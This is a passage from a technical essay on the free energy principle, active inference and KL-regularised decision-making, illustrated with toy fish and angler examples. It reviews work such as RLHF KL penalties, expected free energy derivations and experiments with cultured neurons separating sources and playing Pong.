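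His remedy is to hold the probabilities of outcomes at their true values and minimise free energy over the policy alone. Open water then has a value of 0.6, and the fish crosses with probability 0.08. With the pike, the value is −89.4 and the fish practically never crosses. Fixing the outcome probabilities constrains the form of the belief, as independence assumptions do in a network. Here the restricted belief leads to better choices than the exact posterior, because it includes a fact that the optimality variables left out, that the fish cannot control chance outcomes.

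Ortega and Braun get the same correction by giving each step its own β. For steps that the environment decides, β = 0 gives the ordinary average of 0.6 and β = 1 gives the optimistic 3.72. A negative β describes a cautious agent. At β = −1 the open water is worth 0.11, and as β goes to minus infinity only the worst outcome counts. Engineers use this last case, called robust control, when they distrust their model. Ortega and Braun also use a negative β to model Ellsberg's paradox, in which people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. They have more trouble explaining Allais's paradox, in which people reverse their preferences between gambles as the level of risk changes, and suggest that β may depend on the context. But with a separate β for each step and context, the theory could fit almost any attitude to risk unless something other than the choices determines β.

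*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) points to a further difficulty with Levine's framing when agents don't yet know how their world works, and proposes a modification, K-learning, to give it a sounder statistical basis. In the derivation above, the randomness in the agent's choices doesn't depend on how uncertain it is about the utilities, so the entropy term doesn't represent curiosity. An agent that knew both utilities exactly would still choose the worse option half the time at β = 2.2.

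Developers of language models use the same objective when they fine-tune a model to produce text that people prefer. They subtract from the reward a penalty for the model's KL divergence from the original model, which acts as the default policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best policy is to produce only the text with the highest reward. With it, the best policy is the original model's distribution times the exponential of the reward divided by β, normalised, which they interpret as a Bayesian posterior. (Their β is the weight on the penalty, the inverse of the β used here.) Other methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning also work well. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method succeeds more because it minimises a divergence than because it pursues reward.

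They acknowledge that the Bayesian view does not yet explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The exponential solution gives this pattern if rewards under the original model are normally distributed with variance v. Average reward then rises by βv and the divergence is β²v/2, so the gain is √(2v × KL). But a model partway through training may not match the exponential solution for any value of β.

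### Utility as description length

The translation from reward to probability is available for any agent that maximises expected utility. John Wentworth, posting on the forum LessWrong as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, takes a utility function u over states x of the world and defines a model

p*(x) = exp(αu(x)) / Z, for any positive α.

An efficient code for this model uses −ln p*(x) nats to describe state x, so better states have shorter descriptions. Maximising average utility is therefore the same as minimising average description length. In his example, a builder turns a pile of lumber into a house, which gives the world a shorter description in a code designed for worlds with houses.

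The average description length is H(q) + KL[q ‖ p*], where q is the distribution of states that the agent brings about and p* is the model's distribution. Wentworth interprets minimising the second term as making the world look like the model. For utilities of 0 and 1 and α = 1, the model gives the two states probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. The average length would be 0.58 nats, all of it entropy, if the agent's results matched these probabilities, but only 0.31 nats, all of it divergence, if the agent always brought about the better state. A utility maximiser therefore always chooses the better state instead of matching the model, as a commenter on the post pointed out.

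Matching the model is best only for an agent that minimises the KL divergence alone, which is the free energy minimiser with β = 1 and a uniform default. Its objective differs from that of an agent minimising description length by the entropy term, as the two ways of scoring the fish's routes did earlier. Wentworth suggests adding variables to the description of the world so that total entropy stays constant whatever the agent does. Minimising description length is then equivalent to minimising divergence, but the added variables do not change which action is best, so the agent still brings about the better state every time.

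Other commenters questioned whether description length captures what utility does. If every additional paperclip adds one unit of utility, the weights exp(αu) grow without limit and cannot be normalised into a probability distribution. Wentworth answers that one can build this case up from finite ones and compare only differences in length. Another commenter imagined a world of 100 bits in which an agent likes three quarters of the states. Satisfying the agent shortens the description only from 100 bits to 99.58, however strongly it prefers those states. Wentworth considers this a strength, since such preferences are easy to satisfy.

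He adds that changes in description length have a meaningful size, unlike changes in utility. But that size depends on α, which the agent's preferences do not determine. For example, the better of the two states is 1 nat shorter to describe when α = 1 and 5 nats shorter when α = 5.

### Whether any behaviour fits some reward

One can also run the exponential formula backwards. Take any choice probabilities q and any default p₀ that gives every option some probability, and set

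U(a) = (1/β) ln [q(a)/p₀(a)].

With this utility, the observed behaviour is exactly the best trade-off between reward and information. Ortega and Braun prove that if choices and default stay the same while β changes, the utility function changes to compensate. The table gives four descriptions of an agent that chooses options A and B equally often.

| Default probability of B | β | Utility of B minus utility of A |
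|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | Any positive value | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | −1 |

From the same choices, an observer could conclude that the agent prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent. Levine uses part of this freedom when he notes that one can always absorb a non-uniform default into the reward. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) uses the same freedom to connect economics with active inference. It starts from expected utility with a limit on KL divergence, rearranges the formula for the optimal distribution to give the utility function, and substitutes the result to get a divergence from preferred states, which active inference can also minimise. The agreement between the two theories therefore depends on choosing the utility that produces it.

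*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a way to limit this freedom. It uses causal models to formalise the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. By this standard, a utility function that is inferred from an agent's choices and then used only to explain those same choices does not justify attributing a goal to the agent.

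The exponential formula can pass such a test if the observer estimates its parts separately. Suppose an agent chooses B one time in ten under extreme time pressure and half the time when unhurried. The hurried choices suggest a default probability of 0.1, which makes β times the difference in utility about 2.2. If the observer then trains the agent until it chooses B half the time when hurried, the formula predicts that it will choose B nine times in ten when unhurried. If it chose B only six times in ten, that would count against the model, unless the training had also changed the utilities.

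The formula also implies that adding a third option leaves the ratio between the probabilities of the first two unchanged. Critics have faulted earlier models of choice for the same implication, because people's choices often violate it. Ortega and Braun respond that a new option may change the default policy or β. That may be true, but it answers the criticism only if an experimenter can measure the change independently of the choices it is meant to explain.

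### Several agents at once

The utility of an action often depends on what others do. In *Free-Energy Equilibria*, Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) consider agents that each minimise a free energy, which measures the divergence between an agent's beliefs about the future and a model biased towards what it prefers. A free-energy equilibrium is the analogue for these agents of a Nash equilibrium, in which no perfectly rational player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The agents can differ in how rational they are, and their models of the world can be wrong. A companion paper on single agents, *Path Divergence Objective* (Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues), derives a similar objective from a penalty on processing information, and uses it to model curiosity and the gap between what agents intend and what they do.

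The quantal response equilibrium is an older, simpler relative of these equilibria, in which each player follows the exponential formula given the probabilities of the others' choices. Ortega and Braun identify it as the case of their theory with uniform defaults. *Thermal Min-Max Games* (2026) gives each of two opposed players a separate temperature and shows that, when one moves after the other, the KL penalty leads exactly to the sequential version of this equilibrium.

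Two anglers share a lake. If both fish lightly, each gets 3, and if both fish heavily, each gets 1. If only one fishes heavily, that angler gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Fishing heavily therefore always raises an angler's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3. Suppose each angler's default policy gives the two options equal probability, and β = 2.2. If each minimises their own free energy, each fishes heavily with probability 0.9 and gets 1.2 on average. If they instead minimised the sum of their free energies, each would fish heavily with probability 0.012 and get 2.98 on average. Subtracting the penalty for departing from the default policy leaves each angler with 1.03 in the first case and 2.69 in the second.

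The anglers' payoff falls as they think more clearly, from an average of 2 at β = 0, where they choose at random, towards 1 as β grows. Hyland and colleagues propose to study cooperation through this contrast between separate and joint minimisation. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, find something similar in simulated games, where the agents' expected free energy, a score for plans, isn't necessarily at its minimum for the group as a whole. A group of free energy minimisers therefore doesn't automatically minimise free energy as a group, which is a difficulty for applying the principle to cells, animals and societies alike.

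There can also be several equilibria. Suppose two anglers want only to meet, and each gets 1 if they choose the same side of the lake and 0 otherwise. With equal defaults and β below 2, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Above 2, there are two more, one favouring each side, and at β = 3 each angler picks the favoured side with probability 0.93. The example of the four minnows showed the same pattern, but its one-sided solutions were errors about a fact. The anglers are right to expect each other on the favoured side, because each one's expectation helps make the other's true. Their utilities, defaults and β do not determine which of the two sides is favoured.

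## Expected free energy and preferences written as predictions

An agent that follows the exponential formula needs a utility for every option. Active inference instead uses prior preferences, which are a probability distribution p̃(o) over the outcomes the agent might observe. For a fish that would much rather eat than go hungry, this distribution might give food a probability of 0.9 and hunger 0.1. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning.

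A plan π is a sequence of actions. For each plan, the agent's model predicts the hidden states, q(s|π), and from them the observations, q(o|π). The plan's expected free energy is

G(π) = KL[q(o|π) ‖ p̃(o)] + E_q[H(p(o|s))].

The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes diverge from the preferred ones. The second, called ambiguity, is how uncertain the agent would be about its observations if it knew the hidden state. In the simplest scheme, the agent chooses each plan with probability proportional to exp(−G), so it is more likely to choose plans with lower G. When there is no ambiguity, G equals the risk, which is the divergence that favoured the uncertain route in the example of the fish choosing its way to clear water.

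### From ambiguity to information gain

Writing out the KL divergence gives

G(π) = −E_q[ln p̃(o)] − H[q(o|π)] + E_q[H(p(o|s))].

The last two terms measure how much knowing the hidden state would reduce uncertainty about the observation. This reduction is the mutual information between the two, and it is the same in the other direction, so it also measures how much the observation would reduce uncertainty about the hidden state. Therefore

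G(π) = −E_q[ln p̃(o)] − E_q(o|π) KL[q(s|o, π) ‖ q(s|π)].

The two quantities are the expected log preference and the expected information gain, both with a minus sign. A plan has a low G if the agent expects it to lead to preferred outcomes, to provide information, or both.

Suppose a pike is near with probability 0.5. From the surface, the fish would see a shadow with probability 0.8 if there is a pike and 0.2 if not. At the bottom, mud makes the probability 0.5 whether or not there is a pike. The fish has no preference about seeing a shadow, so p̃ is 0.5 for each outcome. Both plans have zero risk, because a shadow has probability 0.5 under each, which matches p̃. G therefore equals the ambiguity, which is 0.500 nats at the surface and 0.693 at the bottom. In the second form, the expected log preference is −0.693 for both plans, and the information gain is 0.193 at the surface and zero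 at the bottom. The fish favours the surface because it can learn something there about whether a pike is near.

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) also shows that the two forms are equal, but leaves the motivation for G outside its scope. The equality is exact when preferences concern observations. Many researchers instead state preferences over hidden states, p̃(s), and build a biased model p̃(o, s) = p(o|s) p̃(s). They then start from

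G(π) = E_q[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s)],

which equals the divergence of predicted from preferred states plus the ambiguity. To reach the form with information gain, one splits p̃(o, s) into p̃(o) p̃(s|o) and replaces p̃(s|o) with q(s|o, π), the belief the agent would actually hold after the observation.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, describe this replacement as assuming that inference has succeeded. This description is correct if the preferences concern observations and the biased model does not change the posterior. If the preferences concern states, p̃(s|o) uses a prior over the states the agent wants, while q(s|o, π) uses a prior over the states it predicts, so the two would differ even if inference were perfect.

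Kenny shows that the form with information gain is then always less than or equal to the state form. For a fish that prefers there to be no pike, with p̃(s) = 0.9 for that state, the view from the surface has a G of 1.011 nats in the state form and 0.631 nats in the form with information gain. The difference of 0.380 nats is the average divergence between the two posteriors.

Mixing posteriors can cause worse problems in software. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) reports a case in which the computed epistemic value, another name for information gain, is strongly negative, so maximising it does not promote exploration. True information gain is an average KL divergence and can't be negative. But suppose an agent predicts a pike with probability 0.9, looks into water too muddy to see anything, and takes its posterior from a model whose prior is 0.5. That posterior is still 0.5,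 and the formula gives −0.368 nats when the true information gain is zero.

### Why a fish might choose to go hungry

Suppose the fish with preferences of 0.9 for food and 0.1 for hunger chooses between two feeding grounds. One always has food, and the other has food nine days in ten. The fish can see on arrival whether there is food, so the outcome reveals the state and there is no ambiguity.

| Feeding ground | Expected log preference | Information gain | G |
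|---|---|---|---|
| Always has food | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Has food nine days in ten | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The unreliable ground has the lower G, although its expected log preference is worse. Its outcomes match the preferences exactly, so the risk is zero. The fish gains 0.325 nats of information by finding out whether there is food that day, even if it can't use the knowledge. The difference in G is small, so a fish that chooses in proportion to exp(−G) visits the unreliable ground with probability 0.53.

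This is Jaynes's problem applied to outcomes instead of beliefs. When ambiguity is zero, minimising G is the same as maximising H[q(o|π)] − E_q[J(o)], with the constraint function J(o) = −ln p̃(o) and a multiplier of 1. If the fish could bring about any distribution of outcomes, the best one would be p̃ itself, which has the greatest entropy of all distributions with an average J of 0.325. *From pixels to planning* (2024) describes expected free energy in similar terms, as mutual information with added costs or constraints.

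Maximising the entropy of its beliefs keeps the fish from assuming things it doesn't know. This justification doesn't apply to outcomes, because a wide spread of outcomes means the fish goes without food one day in ten when it could have eaten every day.

The rule for choosing plans can produce the same matching when outcomes are certain. If one ground is always full and the other always empty, their values of G are 0.105 and 2.303, and exp(−G) gives 0.9 and 0.1, so the fish swims to the empty ground one day in ten. If it always took the plan with the lowest G, it would eat every day.

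Sharper preferences make the reliable ground more attractive.

| Preferred probability of food | G if there is always food | G if there is food nine days in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.021 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.144 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.367 |

The fish chooses the reliable ground once the preferred probability of food exceeds about 0.963. Even at 0.99, though, it would choose a ground with food on 99 days in 100 over the reliable one, because that ground has a G of zero. Sharpening the preferences reduces how much food the fish will give up, but that amount reaches zero only in the limit as the preferred probability approaches 1.

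More generally, let p̃(o) be proportional to exp(βr(o)), where r is reward and β is the inverse temperature. As β grows, the expected log preference grows with it, while the entropy terms stay bounded if there are finitely many outcomes. G divided by β therefore approaches the largest possible reward minus the plan's expected reward, so the plan with the lowest G is one with the highest expected reward. Information gain also becomes negligible in this limit. Sharpening the preferences to remove the taste for hunger also weakens the agent's curiosity, because both come from the same term.

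### When the plans are optimal

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, ask when an active inference agent maximises reward. They use preferences concentrated entirely on the reward-maximising sequences of states. Taken literally, these preferences give an infinite G to every plan that has any chance of missing those sequences, so comparing imperfect plans requires the limit just described.

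The standard of comparison is Bellman optimality. A rule for choosing actions is Bellman optimal if no other rule has a higher expected total reward from any state at any time. Backward induction can find such a rule by working backwards from the last step, as with the soft Bellman equation. Ernst Zermelo developed this method in 1913 to study chess.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard active inference scheme can produce Bellman optimal actions when it plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further ahead. The standard scheme scores each fixed sequence of actions, whereas backward induction lets each action depend on the state the agent has reached.

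Suppose the fish can stay in the weeds, where it finds food with probability 0.7, or ride a current that carries it to one of two pools with equal probability. The food is on the left in the upper pool and on the right in the lower pool. The plans "ride the current, then turn left" and "ride the current, then turn right" each succeed half the time, so with sharp preferences the standard scheme keeps the fish in the weeds. A fish that rode the current, saw which pool it was in and turned accordingly would always eat. Replanning after each step doesn't help, because the fish never leaves the weeds.

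*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) describes the same weakness. A good first action can look poor because every fixed plan that begins with it looks poor on its own. Da Costa and colleagues examine a remedy, a recursive scheme called sophisticated inference. It scores each action assuming that the agent will choose well from whatever state it reaches. This scheme can produce Bellman optimal actions at any finite horizon, including when the agent has to infer its state from observations.

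These results assume that the agent already knows the rewards and how its actions change the world. The restriction to one step applies in general, but if the fish knows its state and nothing happens by chance, it has nothing to react to, so a fixed plan can be as good as any.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) considers an agent that plans recursively over an unlimited future and discounts later steps. If each action has only one possible result, minimising expected free energy is identical to maximising reward, with the log preference as the reward, even when the preferences are not sharp. This is because the predicted result of an action then has no entropy for the agent to value. If the agent prefers all the states in some region equally and the states outside it are traps, its objective becomes to survive as long as possible.

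An agent that plans optimally will also seek some information without a separate reward for it. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in the left or the right pool, and the fish has time to visit only one. It can first look from the surface to see which pool has the food. It eats half the time if it doesn't look and every time if it does, so a fish that wants only food will look, provided it plans to act on what it sees. The information gain in G adds something only when the agent can't use the information within its planning horizon, or when its planning method doesn't account for that use.

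### Whether G is the free energy of the future

Millidge and colleagues reject the last step of the usual argument for G, because G is not the expected value of F. The argument is that agents minimise free energy, that actions affect only future free energy, and that because the future is uncertain, agents must minimise the expected value of free energy.

After a future observation o, the agent would hold the belief q(s|o, π), and its free energy under the biased model would be the average of ln q(s|o, π) − ln p̃(o, s). Averaging this over the predicted observations gives what Millidge and colleagues call the free energy of the future. G has the same form, except that q(s|π), the belief before the observation, takes the place of the belief after it. The average difference between the logarithms of those two beliefs is the information gain, so

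G = free energy of the future − information gain.

The information gain comes from scoring the plan with a belief the agent will no longer hold when the observation arrives, so averaging F over the future doesn't produce curiosity.

The table compares three objectives on the earlier examples, with preferences stated over observations. The last column gives the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones.

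| Plan | Free energy of the future | G | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed where there is always food | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Feed where there is food nine days in ten | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| Look for the pike from the surface | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Look for the pike from the bottom | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

A fish that minimised the free energy of the future would choose the reliable feeding ground and would not care where it looked from. Millidge and colleagues make the stronger claim that this objective discourages exploration. Whether it does depends on how the preferences enter the biased model. The table uses p̃(o) q(s|o, π), under which gaining information does not change the free energy. If the model is p̃(o) q(s|π) instead, so that preferred observations carry no information about the state, gaining information increases the free energy, and the value for the view from the surface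 rises to 0.886.

Millidge and colleagues propose replacing G with the free energy of the expected future, a divergence between the futures an agent predicts and those it wants. They argue this has a clearer basis than G and still drives the agent to explore. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) splits this free energy into an information gain, which the agent maximises, and a divergence between expected and preferred observations, which it minimises.

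For the plans in the table, the new objective reduces to the last column, and the drive to explore disappears. The surface still offers 0.193 nats of information, but a view that depends on whether there is a pike also departs further from the preferred even split. This adds a penalty of exactly 0.193 nats, which cancels the gain. Kenny cautions that minimising such a divergence need not increase information gain, since both parts depend on the same predictions. Under this objective, the fish also still prefers the unreliable feeding ground.

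Kenny reaches a similar conclusion about G by a different argument. He finds that the usual derivation relies on two approximations. It treats the agent's belief about the hidden states as the same before and after the observation, and it treats the posterior in the biased model as equal to the agent's own. If both held exactly, observations would carry no information about states, so the information gain, which is the term researchers value the formula for, would be zero.

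Without either approximation, Kenny obtains

G = KL[q(s|π) ‖ p̃(s)] + H[q(o|π)],

which gives 0.105 for the reliable feeding ground and 0.325 for the other, the same values as the free energy of the future. He then drops the entropy term and minimises the divergence alone. One reason is practical. Standard algorithms can guarantee that a divergence of this kind falls with every update of the belief, and no such guarantee exists for G. He also regards the entropy term as a possible guard against overconfident predictions, and leaves its usefulness for experiments to decide.

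In the feeding example, dropping this term makes the fish choose to go hungry. Kenny suggests a criterion for planning that is easier to compute, the divergence in the opposite direction, from preferences to predictions, but it has the same problem in a more extreme form. In a one-step problem, it gives the reliable ground an infinite score, because the preferences assign probability 0.1 to hunger and the plan makes hunger impossible.

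### Recovering G by adding priors

Nuijten and colleagues keep the ordinary definition of F and change the model. They multiply the agent's predictive model by its preferences over states, p̃(s), and by further factors that they call epistemic priors. If the agent already knows the parameters of its model, there are two of these:

- exp(H[q(s|π)]) for each plan, which is larger when the plan leads to uncertain states
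- exp(−H[q(o|s)]) for each state, which is larger when the state determines what the agent will observe

F contains the average negative logarithm of every factor in the model. The preferences therefore contribute −E_q[ln p̃(s)], and the factor for plans contributes −H[q(s|π)], averaged over plans. Together these make the risk. The factor for states contributes the ambiguity. The rest of F measures how far the agent's predictions depart from its unbiased model, so

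F = average G + complexity + constant.

Minimising F then gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G − C) times any habit prior, where C is the plan's complexity. If the agent must also learn its parameters, a third epistemic prior adds a reward for observations that would be informative about them.

The algebra works, and in practice it lets an agent plan with the same inference methods it uses for perception, including message passing, instead of searching through plans with a separate algorithm. The 2025 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* draws the larger conclusion that the result restores planning's alignment with the free energy principle. De Vries likewise concludes that choosing plans by G introduces no new principle.

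But the epistemic priors are in effect a new principle. A prior is normally fixed before inference starts, whereas these change whenever the belief q changes, so F no longer bounds the surprisal under any one model. They also already contain what is needed to produce G. For the two feeding grounds, the factors for plans are exp(0) = 1 and exp(0.325) = 1.38, so the fish gives the unreliable ground a probability of 0.58 before its preferences have any influence. Minimising F gives no reason to hold that prior. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* describes G as "explicitly constructed to elicit information-seeking behavior", and so are the factors that reproduce it. The result shows that a free energy minimiser can plan with G, but not that it has to.

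Nuijten and colleagues say their priors are necessary for reliable information seeking, because only the agents with an epistemic term visited an informative cue in their maze tests. But the agents without that term couldn't plan to act on what the cue would show, since their planned actions depended at most on their own physical state. The fish that looked before choosing a pool needed no epistemic prior, because its plan depended on what it saw.

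The construction can also make an agent too optimistic. Suppose a feeding ground has food half the time, and the fish adjusts its predictions as well as its choice of plan to minimise F. The prediction that minimises F is proportional to the square root of the product of the true and preferred probabilities, so the fish expects food with probability 0.75. With the preferences but without the epistemic priors, it would expect food with probability 0.9. The complexity term, which De Vries says keeps plans from becoming too speculative, limits this error but doesn't remove it. Removing it requires holding the predictions at the model's own values, as in Levine's remedy for planning by inferring success.

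*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* gives a different argument for G, based on physics. It considers organisms described at a scale where random fluctuations in their own dynamics average out, even if their surroundings remain noisy. The most likely path of such an organism's internal and active states minimises expected free energy. De Vries adds that agents built from many smaller agents should become predictable in this way, so that their remaining uncertainty is about the world, and he concludes that they will explore. But a household thermostat also responds almost deterministically to what it senses, and it doesn't explore. The argument may justify describing a predictable system by G, with preferences inferred from its usual behaviour, but it doesn't explain why some of these systems explore.

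### The dark room again

The standard reply to the dark-room problem relies on a model in which a long stay in the dark is surprising. Expected free energy allows a second reply that requires no aversion to darkness.

Suppose an agent can observe ten things, darkness and nine different sights, and prefers them all equally. In the dark room it always observes darkness and learns nothing, so G is ln 10 = 2.303. In a lit place, the nine sights are equally likely and each reveals a different hidden state. The information gain of ln 9 = 2.197 reduces G to 0.105, so the agent leaves the dark room for the lit place, where it can learn more.

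This reply depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If the agent gives 0.5 to darkness and divides the other 0.5 equally among the nine sights, G is 0.693 in both places and the agent has no reason to leave. If it gives 0.9 to darkness, it stays. That may be correct for a mole, but much of the agent's behaviour still depends on its preferences, as it did on the model in the older reply. Curiosity can also run out, because once the agent knows a scene that never changes, looking at it yields no more information than darkness does.

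The form of G that the agent uses also matters. A dark room looks the same whatever the hidden state is, so its observations are completely uninformative but also completely unambiguous. This makes it a counterexample to De Vries's claim that the ambiguity term penalises plans with uninformative observations. If the agent's preferences are over states, and it values dark and lit places equally, G can be the same in a dark room as in a place where every hidden state is visible. Nuijten and colleagues' additional prior would break the tie only if the agent treated what it could learn in the light as an unknown parameter of its model.

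Curiosity also gives an agent no reason to leave the dark room if the agent minimises only the free energy of the future. With ten equally preferred outcomes, the dark room and the alternative both score 2.303, so the agent needs built-in preferences to leave.

Information gain can also create the opposite problem. Suppose an agent has equal preferences for seeing heads, seeing tails and seeing nothing, and its model includes which way a coin has landed. Watching the coin has a G of 0.405 and looking away has a G of 1.099, so the agent would keep watching toss after toss, even though no toss helps it predict the next or do anything else.

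### Whether desires are predictions

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, objects to the whole approach, arguing that desires are not predictions. A farmer can want rain while expecting a drought. If the forecast worsens, the farmer should expect less rain but has no reason to want less. Because evidence should change expectations but need not change desires, an agent that stores both as the same kind of belief can confuse them. Buckley and colleagues' simulated agent confused its desired and expected temperatures when it could not move.

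Expected free energy avoids this mistake by using two distributions, a prediction q(o|π) that changes with the evidence and a preference p̃(o) that stays fixed. In Millidge and colleagues' description, the agent infers which actions it would most probably have taken, given that it achieved its goals. It doesn't have to believe that it will achieve them. But most of Byrnes's point still holds, because if p̃ doesn't respond to evidence and doesn't represent what the agent expects, calling it a prior belief adds nothing to calling it a preference.

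The objection is weaker for simple movements. When a brain predicts that an arm will rise and reflexes then raise it, the prediction comes true within a fraction of a second, so wanting and expecting hardly differ. They differ more when a goal is distant or the agent may never reach it.

Writing a desire as a probability also gives it two incompatible meanings. If the fish's preference is a utility, food is worth ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = 2.2 nats more than hunger, and the fish would never choose to be hungry. If it is a prediction, the fish expects to be hungry one day in ten, and it has to go hungry sometimes to make the prediction come true. The expected log preference treats p̃ as a utility, while the divergence from preferred outcomes treats it as a prediction.

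Some accounts of active inference take the second meaning literally and identify preferences with the states an organism usually occupies. Kenny gives an organism's steady-state distribution as an example of a preference distribution. This may give sensible results for an animal that is doing well. But a fish in a poor lake that has found food on only six days in ten would have preferences of 0.6 for food and 0.4 for hunger. If it then discovered a feeding ground that always had food, going there would have a G of 0.511, while keeping its old habits would have a G of zero.

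## Tests with simulated agents and living neurons

An observer can explain almost anything an agent does by choosing its preferences or priors after watching it. Unexpected behaviour counts against the model if earlier trials have already fixed those preferences and priors.

An experiment can therefore refute a particular generative model, together with its rule for updating beliefs or choosing actions, but not the free energy principle itself, which its defenders describe as mathematics. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, accept that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so they go beyond fitting a model and test whether one estimated from early data can predict later data. This is a good standard, but success supports the model more than the principle, because a failure would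 only have led them to look for another model.

Software agents need a different test, because finding that an agent minimises free energy shows nothing by itself if engineers built it to do so. It is more informative to test whether the agent outperforms competing agents, and which part of its design is responsible.

### Rat neurons and two hidden sources

Isomura and colleagues grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off randomly and independently, and 32 of the electrodes delivered a mixture of the two as electrical pulses, once per second. Half of these 32 electrodes copied source 1 with probability 0.75 and source 2 otherwise, and the other half did the reverse. The task resembles picking out one voice at a noisy party. The neurons received no reward or correction during the training, which took about 14 hours and consisted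 of 100 sessions, each with 256 seconds of stimulation and 244 seconds of rest.

Over the sessions, neurons at some electrodes came to respond mainly to source 1 and neurons at others mainly to source 2. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many neurons need to strengthen their connections, reduced this specialisation.

Isomura and colleagues model the culture as two units, each with an activity x between 0 and 1 that follows

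dx/dt ∝ −ln[x/(1 − x)] + Wo + h,

where o is the pattern of pulses, W holds the connection strengths and h is a threshold term. They integrate the right-hand side to find a function that the activity descends, and show that it matches F for a generative model with two hidden sources, apart from small terms. The activity x then encodes the probability that a source is on, W encodes a belief about how the sources are mixed, and h includes the prior.

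The logarithm in this equation represents current leaking from the neuron. It is also the slope of the entropy of the belief (x, 1 − x), so it pulls the activity towards 0.5. If Wo and h add up to ln 4, the activity settles at 0.8, the same as the fish's belief after the shadow. Without the leak, the activity would rise to 1. The leak thus acts as the entropy term, and the input supplies the constraint. But neurons leak current whether or not their activity encodes a belief, so the leak alone is not evidence of inference.

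In simulations, the network learned to separate the sources when it assigned each one the correct prior probability of being on, 0.5, but did poorly when that prior was 0.2 or 0.8. A wrong prior matters mostly while the network is still learning the mixture, because once it has learned the mixture, the pulses are nearly conclusive evidence of which sources are on. Every electrode delivers a pulse when both sources are on, and none does when both are off. If only source 1 is on, a typical pattern favours it over source 2 alone by a factor of 3¹⁶, or about 43 million.

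To imitate the wrong priors, Isomura and colleagues made some cultures less excitable with diazepam and others more excitable with bicuculline. Both drugs suppressed the specialisation, as expected from the simulations. This is weak evidence for the model, because most theories of learning predict that a culture will learn badly when it is much too quiet or much too active.

Predicting later sessions is a stronger test. Isomura and colleagues estimated the threshold and the initial connection strengths from the first ten sessions, then predicted the other 90 without using any more neural recordings. In 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4% to the end. The model also predicted more than 80% of the neuronal responses in session 100.

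The 4% is a squared error divided by the squared size of the connections, so the typical error could be as much as a fifth of the typical strength. The "observed" strengths also come from fitting the same model to the recordings, so the prediction of responses is better evidence. The error figure alone does not measure how much the model improves on a useful baseline, such as a forecast that nothing changes after session ten.

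A researcher who knew nothing of Bayesian inference could have made the same predictions from the same equations, using another name for F. The substantive claim, which could have turned out false, is that a single function governs both the fast changes in activity and the slow changes in connections, so that one can derive the learning rule from the activity. Isomura and colleagues argue that simpler rules, which only strengthen connections between neurons that are active together, cannot separate the sources.

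Two earlier experiments support the same conclusion. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* reported the specialisation itself. *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) compared recorded responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. A review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls the 2023 study the most direct evidence so far that cultures perform variational inference. Isomura took part in all three experiments, so the earlier two are not independent replications.

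### Neurons that play Pong

The neurons in these experiments could not affect their inputs. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that lets cultured neurons act by connecting them to a simulated game of Pong. The neurons are cortical cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells, and each array holds about a million of them, according to *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the work. Eight electrodes signal the position of the ball, and activity in two other regions moves the paddle up or down.

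When the paddle hits the ball, all the electrodes deliver the same burst, at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture receives unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses per second for four seconds. Kagan and colleagues reason that a culture that minimises free energy should come to avoid whatever leads to unpredictable input. Because the stimulation is random, the culture cannot learn to predict it and can reduce the surprisal only by acting.

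They measured the average number of hits in a rally over 399 sessions, comparing the first five minutes with the last fifteen.

| Group | Sessions | Rallies became longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse cells (9 cultures) | 101 | Yes |
| Human cells (11 cultures) | 138 | Yes |
| Dishes without cells | 80 | No |
| Cultures with no information about the ball | 42 | No |
| Simulated players driven by noise | 38 | No |

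In the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of culture outperformed every control group. The human cells began worse than the dishes without cells, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start. The evidence comes from only 20 cultures, which played about twelve sessions each, and sessions with the same culture are not independent.

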